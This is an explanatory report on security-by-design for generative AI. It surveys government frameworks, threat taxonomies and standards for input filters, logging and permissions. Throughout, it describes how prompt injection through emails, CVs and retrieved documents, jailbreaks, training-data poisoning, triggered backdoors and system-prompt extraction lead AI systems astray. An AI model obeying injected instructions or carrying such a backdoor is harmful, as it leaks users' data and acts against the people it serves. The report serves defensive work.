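# Security-by-design for generative AI: input filters, forensic tools and new kinds of attack

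## What does security-by-design mean for a generative AI system?

Security-by-design is the practice of building security into every phase of a system's life, from design to retirement, instead of adding it afterwards. The practice comes from ordinary software and is harder to apply to generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns from large amounts of data to produce new text, images or other media. These models accept plain language as input and may respond differently to the same input. Governments have therefore asked developers to keep the old practice and add new safeguards. These include input filters, which check text before the model acts on it, and forensic tools, which investigators use to reconstruct an attack or look for something malicious inside a model. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*, which Singapore published in 2024, includes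 both.

### An email assistant and its parts

A company might give its staff an email assistant that reads messages, searches files and sends replies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system and gives a typical request, in which the user opens a message and tells the assistant to reply with the information the sender wants, using the user's own recent emails.

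The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Ordinary software handles the rest. When the request arrives, this software starts with the developer's standing instructions, which set out the assistant's role and limits and which the user normally never sees. It adds the user's request and the open message, then searches the mailbox and adds whatever looks relevant. This last step is called retrieval, or "grounding" in Microsoft's terminology. Everything the model reads before it answers is called the context.

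The model's answer is also text, but it can include a request to use a tool. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs for the model, such as searching the mailbox again, opening an attachment or sending a message to a particular address. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the reply has been sent. A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides agents into much the same parts. It adds memory, which lets the model draw on earlier interactions, and two parts meant for safety: controls, such as limits on access or a human's approval, and a log of what the agent did.

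Commercial products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across Outlook, Word and other office programs, follow this pattern. According to Microsoft's transparency note, Copilot makes the user's prompt more specific, adds content from emails, chats and documents, and sends the result to the model. It then runs checks on the response, including content classifiers and tests for security and privacy, before showing it to the user. Copilot retrieves only data that the user already has permission to open.

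That last rule keeps a curious employee out of a colleague's files, but it does little against an outsider. The assistant works with the user's access rights, so an outsider needs none of their own, and anyone who knows the user's address can get text to the assistant by email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that an outsider is a more likely attacker than the user, because the user gains nothing by tricking an assistant that can do only what the user can already do, while a stranger might gain confidential data or get a message sent in the user's name.

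### Why instructions and data arrive as one text

An AI assistant should carry out the user's request within the developer's rules, and treat a stranger's email only as material to work on. Inside the model, the differences between these three texts largely disappear. The software joins them end to end and cuts the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up each token in a fixed table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding, and all further computation starts from those numbers. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has one embedding per token. The word "send" therefore enters as the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Developers can label the parts, with a sentence saying that an email follows or with special tokens that mark where it begins and ends, but the model still has to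 infer from such clues which text to obey.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a flaw that plagued websites for years. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website inserts what a visitor types into a form directly into a query, a visitor who types SQL can make the database carry out a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's words separately, so the database engine never treats those words as a command.

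A language model has no such separate slot. David C argues that the model only ever predicts the next token, and that any attempt to tell it which parts of its input are data imposes a distinction that the technology lacks. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. He doubts that developers will ever rule it out as thoroughly as they can rule out SQL injection.

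Zverev and colleagues are more hopeful, and they tried to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. Their method, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data by turning each pair of numbers 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The model then represents "send" in an email differently from "send" in an instruction, from the first layer onward. The researchers applied this to six open models with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on ordinary examples of following instructions, with no attacks included. They then tested the models on 9,160 pairs of instructions and data, inserting an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it carries out the extra instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data. Scores were 12 to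 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models with conventional embeddings.

Attacks became less effective too. On one benchmark of instructions planted in data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on average. On a harder one it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. So the single stream is partly a result of the architecture, and changing the architecture helps. But more than a quarter of the attacks on the harder benchmark still worked, and these were fixed attacks on small models rather than attacks tailored to the defence. The method also depends on the software being able to identify beforehand which text is data. That is easy enough for an email assistant, but not for a general chatbot, where a user may paste in an article and a question together.

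### What the practice looks like in ordinary software

Security-by-design aims to reduce both vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can use, and the attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker can get something into or out of a system. The email assistant's attack surface includes the inbox, every file the search can reach and every tool. If the staff only need drafts, the developer can leave out the tool that sends mail, which closes one route for an attacker without anyone having to recognise an attack.

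The "Secure by Design" guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre covers a product's whole life. Under this approach, manufacturers set security requirements while the product is still an idea or an early design, partly because later repairs are expensive and partly because an early choice can remove a whole class of vulnerabilities before anyone writes code. They ship the product with its safest settings switched on. They test what it should refuse to do as well as what it should do, and they keep looking for flaws and fixing them after release. They also plan for the product's retirement, when someone has to close the accounts, remove the software and archive or destroy the data, because attackers often exploit systems that their owners have stopped maintaining.

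Singapore adopted security-by-design before it turned to generative AI. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) offers owners of critical infrastructure a Security-by-Design Framework, which CSA's *Supplementary references* describe as a key component of the code of practice for such systems. In October 2023, CSA also endorsed a US-led international guide on secure-by-design software, according to its *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023).

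SQL injection shows what security-by-design can achieve and how long it can take. According to David C, the attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites used databases and few of their developers had dealt with the risk. After a decade of breaches, better defaults made the flaw rare on websites. He fears a repeat, because companies are adding generative AI to most of their applications in the same way. Developers of an AI email assistant also lack a complete fix like the one web developers could adopt, so much of what design can do is limit the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

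### The security part of Singapore's 2024 framework

IMDA consulted the public on a draft of the framework between 16 January and 15 March 2024, according to *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The finished framework, which IMDA issued with the AI Verify Foundation, covers nine "dimensions", from accountability and data to the use of AI for the public good. Security is the sixth and fills a single page. The framework is government guidance rather than law, and Singapore has no statute that regulates AI directly, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation.

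The AI Verify Foundation divides AI security issues into two groups. Many are familiar issues that existing methods already address, and the Foundation gives the example of supply-chain risks in middleware, the software that connects a model to everything else. In the email assistant, this might be a tampered library that handles the link to the mail server, which a security team knows how to look for whether or not a language model is involved. The second group consists of new ways of attacking the model itself, such as a message that redirects it or training data that someone has tampered with. The Foundation calls this a "nascent space" and adds that similar security concepts may still apply.

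The division helps decide who should examine what, but an attack on the assistant would involve both sides of it. A stranger's email that takes over the model is a new kind of attack. The harm comes when the software sends a file to an outside address, and a conventional limit on permitted recipients can stop that even if the attacker fully controls the model.

The Foundation keeps the standard definition of security-by-design, which is to reduce vulnerabilities and the attack surface by including security in every phase of development and use. It names development, evaluation, operations and maintenance as key stages, but not retirement, which has its own chapter in the Australian guidance. It then gives two reasons why the approach may need refinement.

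Attackers can write their input in natural language, which makes suitable controls hard to design. Next-generation firewalls inspect traffic between computers, and data-loss tools look for confidential material leaving the network. Both typically rely on restricting protocols and on predefined filters, so they work poorly on open-ended communication such as shifting dialogue, long texts, source code and, where a model accepts them, images, video and sound. For example, a malicious message reaches an email assistant over the same permitted connection as every other message and contains only ordinary sentences. A data-loss tool can recognise a credit card number in an outgoing message by its format, but it is much less able to recognise a confidential plan that the assistant has summarised in its own words.

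The other reason is that generative AI is probabilistic. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually draws from those probabilities, so the same email can produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The Foundation observes that this undermines the traditional evaluations that developers rely on to refine a system and reduce its risks. Suppose an attack works once in a hundred attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it work, and would need 299 clean runs to rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand assistants can expect ten successes. The 299 runs would also cover only one wording of the attack, and an attacker can choose among endless others.

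### Filters and forensic tools

The Foundation concludes from these two difficulties that developers need new or adapted concepts, and that new tools "have to be developed". It says the tools "may include" two kinds.

The two-sentence entry on input filters describes input moderation tools that "detect unsafe prompts", for example by blocking malicious code, and that need tailoring to the risks of a particular domain. A hospital's filter should presumably differ from a bank's. The entry doesn't specify how a filter should identify unsafe prompts, how many attacks it should catch or how many harmless messages it may block by mistake. It also doesn't define "prompt". If the word covers only what the user types, a filter on the email assistant would check the text least likely to be hostile and miss the stranger's message.

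Filters, too, already existed in 2024. The same framework's chapter on development and deployment mentions input and output filters as techniques for reducing harmful output, in a passage on safety practices that the industry was beginning to share. The call to develop new tools is therefore best read as a call for better filters that can withstand an attacker.

The framework's entry on forensics covers two different jobs. It says that digital forensics tools already help investigators analyse digital data, such as the contents of files, to reconstruct a cybersecurity incident. It also says that new tools "should be explored" to help "identify and extract malicious codes that might be hidden within" a generative AI model. The two jobs call for different evidence and often for different people.

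Suppose the email assistant has sent a contract to an unknown address. An investigator who wants to reconstruct the incident needs to know which messages the model had in its context, what the user had asked for, and which tool ran at what time. The model file is unlikely to help, since the attack need not have changed the model at all. The evidence lies in records, if somebody kept them, and the framework's security page does not list any that a developer should keep. (IMDA's framework for agents does count logging among an agent's core components, an addition in the version of May 2026.)

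Suppose instead that the company has downloaded its model from a public website and wants to know whether it is safe to install. With no incident and no records to read, someone has to examine the model itself, where "malicious codes" could mean two things. It could mean program code that runs when a computer opens the file, much like an ordinary virus. It could also mean a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learned in training and shows only when a secret trigger appears. A backdoor of this kind has no separate piece of code to extract. The framework does not specify which meaning it intends. Its chapter on accountability offers a simpler precaution for anyone who uses a freely available model, which is to download it from a reputable platform.

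## Which threats to generative AI are new?

Most attacks on generative AI systems have an older counterpart in ordinary software. Usually the mechanism differs, and that determines whether an old defence still works. Attacks can be sorted by what the attacker can control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers' capabilities this way. An attacker may be able to send queries to the model, change documents that it will read, change its training data or change the model itself. Anyone who can send a message to the email assistant's user can change what the model reads.

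### Attacks through the text that a model reads

Prompt injection is direct when the user types it. For example, an employee might try to get the email assistant to break one of the developer's rules, such as a ban on sending whole folders outside the company. This resembles an attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form. The employer bears the harm, but the employee has little to gain. Direct injection matters more when a system has rights that its users lack, such as a shop's chatbot that can look up every customer's orders.

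In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read, without accessing the assistant directly. The user is often the victim. Several of the examples Vassilev and colleagues give involve email. A message might make the model forward certain mail to the attacker or send similar malicious messages to all the user's contacts, much as email worms did around 2000. Injected text can also falsify a summary, or make the assistant useless, without leaking anything, by telling the model that it may not use its search tool. *Prompt Injections* (2026), a warning from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) to US state and local governments, reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal information and gain lasting access to systems.

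An injected email normally takes effect when the assistant reads it. The effect lasts longer if the attacker's text enters a store that the assistant consults repeatedly, such as a searchable collection of company documents or the assistant's own memory of past sessions. The closest precedent is stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves a script on a web page and the browsers of later visitors run it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document in a searchable collection served several malicious goals. The document does not need to contain an instruction. If an outsider gets a false bank account number into a supplier's file, the assistant may pass it on while doing exactly what the user asked, and a filter that looks for commands will not catch it.

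### How far prompt injection resembles SQL injection

The comparison with SQL injection has had official support. Vassilev and colleagues write that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw they call similar to the one behind SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025, David C was calling the comparison dangerous on the centre's website.

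Prompt injection and SQL injection have the same cause, which is that trusted instructions are mixed with a stranger's text. But the comparison is misleading about the remedy, because a conventional language model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. A filter with a list of forbidden phrases is no substitute, since, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A company that expects a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection may buy a product that promises to stop prompt injection, and then give its assistant too much access.

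David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". The email assistant fits this description well, and at worst a stranger could do anything that direct access to its tools would allow.

A simple rule from an online discussion is that while a model handles someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, the rule would protect an email assistant by stopping it from answering senders' questions with information from the user's mailbox, which is its typical job.

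The rule also offers little protection when the attacker only wants to change the model's answer. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. The attack works even if the model has no access to tools, because the candidate only wants a good score. Restricting privileges therefore makes most sense for agents that can act, while somebody still has to check the advice of systems that only advise.

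### Jailbreaks, misuse and attacks carried out with AI

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, if the email assistant refuses to write a fraudulent letter from a bank, an employee might reword the request until it complies. The employee controls only the prompt, and the harm falls on people outside the company. The word comes from phones, where the attacker was also the legitimate user, an owner removing the manufacturer's restrictions.

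Misuse is the broader term, and means that the person who controls the prompt uses a working model for a harmful purpose. This doesn't always require a jailbreak. A polite payment reminder reads the same whether the debt is real or invented, so the assistant may write one for a fraudster without any sign that the request is fraudulent. The older equivalent is fraud with a word processor, which no change to the software's security would have prevented either.

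IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes jailbreaking and prompt injection as distinct techniques that can assist each other, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak overcomes limits on what the model will help with, whereas a prompt injection makes the model follow the wrong person's instructions.

Jailbreak attempts usually concern a harmful subject, such as weapons or fraud, which a filter can look for. An injected email may contain only an instruction to send a contract to a certain address, which would be an ordinary request if it came from the user. To catch it, the filter has to take account of where the text came from. The categories overlap in practice. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the user, yet they also list jailbreaking among the techniques of outsiders who plant instructions in documents.

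An attack *with* an AI system is different from an attack *on* one. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails and sends them to a company, the criminal has not attacked the company's email assistant, and the prompts never pass through its input filter. The chatbot's provider might have blocked the prompts and may have a record of them, but if the criminal runs a freely available model on a private computer, no provider can block or record them.

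Catalogues of attacks now have to cover both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, whose victims may not use any AI themselves. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October release of ATT&CK, the US non-profit research organisation's catalogue of attackers' methods. The release adds "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

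### Attacks on the model before anyone uses it

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour. The attacker may never have any contact with the developer, because developers gather training text from many websites. Some datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of pages, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Every product built on the resulting model, such as an email assistant, might then give false summaries of any message that mentions a particular company.

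Tampering with a dataset resembles tampering with a supplier's goods, and one conventional defence also applies. If the publisher provides a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, anyone who downloads the dataset can check whether it has changed. This check cannot detect content that was already malicious when the publisher computed the hash.

An attacker can also create a backdoor, hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, by poisoning data or by training a model and offering it for download. With a backdoor, the email assistant might work normally until a message contained a certain phrase, then forward the user's mail. Dishonest programmers have long left similar backdoors in software, such as secret passwords, but a reviewer can find those by reading the program. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which nobody can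 read in this way. In experiments that Vassilev and colleagues cite, some backdoors survived both further training for a particular task and further safety training.

Malicious code in a model file is easily mistaken for a backdoor, because either can arrive with a downloaded model. MITRE (2024) describes how researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an open-source image-recognition model. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This example ran automatically and did not use the model's ability to recognise images. The model file only carried it, as office documents carried macro viruses. If the company downloaded such a file for its email assistant, the ransomware could lock its computers before the assistant read any messages.

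A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, does nothing until the model runs and receives the trigger, and it contains no code for a malware scanner to find. This is why Vassilev and colleagues say that conventional scanning of model files can deal with some supply-chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model takes new methods. Singapore's call for tools to find "malicious codes" in a model could therefore mean extending existing malware scanning or doing something that security teams have never had to do.

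### Extraction of secrets, training data and models

An attacker can also use a model's answers to learn information that its owner meant to keep private. The easiest target is often hidden text in the context, such as the developer's instructions. In research that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of these hidden prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. If the developer of the email assistant had put a mail-server password in its instructions, a curious employee might obtain it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, now tells developers to treat nothing in the hidden context as secret, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of OWASP's latest list by the security company Invicti.

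Training data can leak too, because models memorise some of it. If the company had trained its assistant on staff email, one employee might get it to complete a sentence from a colleague's message. The rule that the assistant retrieves only what its user may open wouldn't prevent this, since the text would come from the model's weights. This kind of leak has a precedent in statistical databases, where researchers have reconstructed individual records from published totals.

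Attackers may target the model itself. A competitor could reverse-engineer it by sending many queries to work out its parameters or train an imitation. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used queries alone to discover the internal dimensions of commercial language models and reconstruct one layer, which is far from a complete copy. The owner could still lose more than trade secrets, because an attacker who knows a model's weights can prepare stronger attacks against it.

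### How NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify the threats

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, make it misbehave, obtain private information or enable misuse. Direct prompt injection can serve all four goals, so it appears under each. The taxonomy dates from March 2025, and NIST (2026) still listed it among its resources in January 2026. But its section on agents is only two paragraphs long and describes research on their security as early-stage.

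MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI, follows the course of an intrusion. Its July 2026 version has 16 "tactics", or aims, such as gathering information, gaining access and stealing data. Each tactic includes specific techniques, which have grades from "feasible" through "demonstrated" to "realized". MITRE has also extended the catalogue to agents, beginning with 14 techniques and sub-techniques developed with the security company Zenity.

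ATLAS gives a rough measure of how much is new. Fourteen of its 16 tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on one. Attackers of AI systems therefore mostly have the same goals as attackers of other computer systems, but use new methods to achieve them.

OWASP ranks risks to help developers set priorities. It has one list for applications that use a language model as a component and another for agents. The agent list, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025, covers risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

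For its August 2026 language-model list, OWASP checked expert opinion against incident records for the first time. Invicti reports that the records covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first, as it had in earlier editions, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

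Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that fewer successful attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop prompt injection. This may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat or if victims never discovered the attacks, and we can't tell from the figures which explanation is correct. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects professional judgement more than recorded harm.

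The classifications disagree about what counts as a threat. OWASP's list includes misinformation, where a model produces a convincing error. Misinformation ranked near the top on incidents, but it requires no attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures. OWASP's third entry, excessive agency, means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. This design weakness makes a successful attack more damaging. Even OWASP's definition of prompt injection includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend.

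They also file the same attack in different places:

- **Prompt injection.** Vassilev and colleagues separate the direct and indirect forms because the attackers differ. MITRE places prompt injection under "Execution", according to the copy of its entry in PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection*, and MITRE describes that tactic as an attempt to run malicious code. This is close to the view that David C wants defenders to give up.
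- **Poisoned stores.** These are a form of indirect prompt injection for Vassilev and colleagues. OWASP has one entry for weaknesses in retrieval stores and, on its agent list, another for poisoned memory.
- **Copying a model.** Vassilev and colleagues treat this as a breach of privacy, while OWASP includes it under "unbounded consumption", because the attacker exploits a lack of limits on queries.

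Two companies that count incidents under different schemes can't directly compare their totals. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the entries to nine other frameworks. Invicti names ATLAS as one of the nine, but not the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

### Where a filter or forensic tool could act

When choosing safeguards, it is most useful to distinguish threats by where the attacker's material enters the system, because a filter has to be placed at or after that point. Investigators also need different evidence for each threat.

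| Threat | Where a filter could act | What a forensic tool could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user's message; the tool request that follows | The conversation and the log of tool use |
| Indirect prompt injection | Emails, files and tool results before they enter the context; the tool request that follows | The full context and tool log, to link an action to the text that caused it |
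| Jailbreaks and other misuse, including attacks carried out with AI | The user's message and the model's answer, at the provider of the model | The provider's account and conversation records |
| Data poisoning | Training data, before training starts | Records of where the data came from and when it changed |
| Backdoor in the weights | Incoming text that contains the trigger, if anyone knows it; the tool request that follows | The model's weights and its behaviour in tests |
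| Malicious code in a model file | The file, before a computer opens it; a prompt filter has no role | The file and the computer that opened it |
| Poisoned retrieval store or memory | New entries before the software saves them; stored text each time it enters the context | The history of each entry, including who added it |
| Extraction of secrets, training data or the model | Suspicious series of queries; answers before they leave the system | Query records, compared across accounts and over time |

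## Which safeguards do governments and standards bodies recommend?

Governments and standards bodies mostly agree on how to secure an AI system. The main documents since Singapore's 2024 framework recommend checking what enters the system, limiting what it can do, keeping records, vetting outside components and testing. They differ in legal force and in how precisely they describe each safeguard. For example, some call for a filter that examines prompts while the system is running, but the main European standard leaves that choice to the developer. The two documents with the most detailed security advice give no test results for the measures they recommend.

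### Which documents are binding

The most detailed general standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted on 8 December 2025 as European Standard EN 304 223. It developed from a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April, with 13 principles and 72 more specific provisions. The UK planned to update its code to match the new standard, according to a January 2026 notice on Wired-Gov.

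In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to meet the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard is not law, so companies can ignore it unless a customer or regulator requires it.

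The EU's AI Act is law, but its security duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply yet. Article 15 requires such systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. From December 2027, for example, the developer of a model that scores job applicants will have a legal duty to guard against instructions hidden in a CV. An ordinary email assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

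The EU AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to test their models against attacks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safety measure, and asks that such measures hold up against jailbreaks. These provisions mainly address misuse and theft of the model, so a company that builds an email assistant on such a model still has to deal with hostile emails itself.

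China combines binding rules with a detailed standard. Its interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out what to assess in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced that document in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a provider that wants to pass the assessment has good reason to follow it.

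The 2024 text requires providers to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden") or similar methods. Providers must suspend service to a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. They must also monitor input for technical attacks, including injection attacks. Much of the rest concerns political and social content, so this is a censorship rule as well as a security rule.

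### Input checks and permissions in the ETSI standard

If a company builds its email assistant on another firm's model, the company is both a Developer and a System Operator under ETSI's definitions, because it adapts an AI system and runs it. The firm that made the model is also a Developer. Anyone who controls permissions for the data or vouches for its integrity is a Data Custodian.

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires all three groups to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model". Sanitisation means removing errors and malicious content from data. They must repeat the checks when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This timing suits data poisoning, which happens before or during training, but is poorly suited to prompt injection, which can arrive in a stranger's email long after the design work is over. No provision mentions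 a filter that examines each prompt or email as it arrives. The standard defines "guardrails" as rules that limit a system's outputs and behaviour, but its provisions mention them only as something developers should document.

ETSI's (2025) separate guide to the April specification extends the checks to "runtime inputs". Its example is a chatbot that sanitises user prompts to reduce the risk of prompt injection. But the guide contains only suggestions, and the example doesn't cover the documents a model retrieves, so it would miss the stranger's email. Elsewhere the guide recommends input validation to "prevent" prompt injection, which David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't think anyone can do.

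A broader rule, Provision 5.1.2-2, could still lead a developer to install a filter. It requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. If the email assistant can't do so as built, the company must change it but can choose how. It might add a filter or remove the tool that sends mail.

Provision 5.1.2-6 is firmer on permissions. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators shall grant it only the permissions it needs for its function, and shall assess the risks of those permissions. ETSI's guide explains that an agent's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker can manipulate them. It suggests listing every connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm the system could do with them, including by using its connections in the wrong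 order or for the wrong purpose.

The weakness of this rule is that the company defines the assistant's function. An assistant that is supposed to search all mail and answer anyone needs permission to read all mail and write to anyone, which is enough to leak a contract. Minimal permissions help most when someone first asks whether the function is too broad. For example, a company might decide that the assistant needs to reply only to the sender of the open message, and block every other address.

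### Records, hashes and sources of training data

ETSI requires two kinds of record that an investigator might use. Developers must create an audit trail of the operation and management of models, datasets and the prompts built into the system (provision 5.1.2-3). This would show whether someone had changed the email assistant's standing instructions the week before an incident. Operators must log system and user actions to support compliance, investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities (provision 5.4.2-1). ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that operators analyse the logs for anomalies.

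The logging requirement does not specify how much to record or how long to keep it. "System and user actions" plainly includes the assistant sending a contract to an outside address. It less clearly includes the text of the stranger's email, which is an input rather than an action. A company could therefore reasonably claim to comply with a log that shows what the assistant did but not why. For systems that retrieve documents, ETSI's guide suggests logging the search terms and the identifiers of the documents retrieved, and keeping snapshots of smaller collections. For critical systems with compliance obligations, it recommends storage that nobody can overwrite. These suggestions would help an investigator find the email that caused the leak, if the mailbox still held a copy.

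Clause 5.2.4 sets requirements that apply before the system runs. Developers must release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. Developers who train on public data must also document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI's reason is that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

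The same clause recommends recording at least the source of each item, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. With the address alone, nobody could tell that a developer who copied a site in March has the version from before an attacker took it over in June. Yet this level of detail is only recommended, so a developer can meet the requirement with a much vaguer account of its sources.

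ETSI requires developers to put every system they release through a security assessment, and operators to test it before deployment with the developer's support. Anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it. ETSI recommends independent testers but does not require them. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The provisions set no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of attempts.

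Provision 5.1.3-4 of the standard states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite the controls. If developers find a threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Since ETSI does not expect any system to stop every attack, "withstand" in provision 5.1.2-2 is best read as keeping the damage within acceptable bounds.

### Advice on agents

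Guidance written for agents lists more safeguards. The main example is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May. The advice is voluntary and covers design, development, deployment and operation.

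The six agencies recommend "prompt injection filters" and analyzing what inputs mean. They also recommend checking all agent inputs and placing security controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls. In the email assistant, this would cover the user's request, the stranger's message and the results of a mailbox search. But the agencies write that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks, and they don't estimate how much these controls help.

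The agencies put more weight on limiting what an agent can do. They say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and their examples of excessive permission include an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They recommend giving an agent credentials for powerful actions only when it needs them. A human should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

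The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies would find this hard to accept because, read strictly, it would rule out one of the most obvious uses of the technology. An assistant that reads a manager's whole mailbox will come across contracts, salaries and complaints. The agencies argue that security practices and standards are immature, so organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and gradually give agents more freedom.

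Their advice on logs is also more specific than ETSI's. Operators should record prompts, tool calls, memory use, decisions and actions, including which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and deleting records should require a person's approval. A log of actions alone would not be enough in one of the guidance's examples, where an attacker takes over an agent that manages purchasing. The agent changes contracts and approves payments under its own trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

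The agencies warn that logging long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produces enormous logs with much repetition, making useful information hard to extract. They recommend storage-efficient methods that keep the critical information, but leave operators to work out what an investigator will consider critical. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, adds voluntary advice on retaining evidence when an AI agent acts outside its instructions.

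A safeguard against one risk can increase another. To reduce factual errors, the agencies advise developers to supply a model with relevant information through retrieval, but they also warn that outside data can carry prompt injections into the context. A developer who adds retrieval to make an assistant more accurate also gives attackers another way in, which the developer then has to secure.

Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA published in January 2026 and revised in May, takes a similar approach but puts less emphasis on avoiding sensitive work. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks first and set its limits accordingly. It also recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, requiring strict formats for the inputs it sends to tools, testing whole tasks repeatedly and introducing the agent gradually.

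### NIST's profiles

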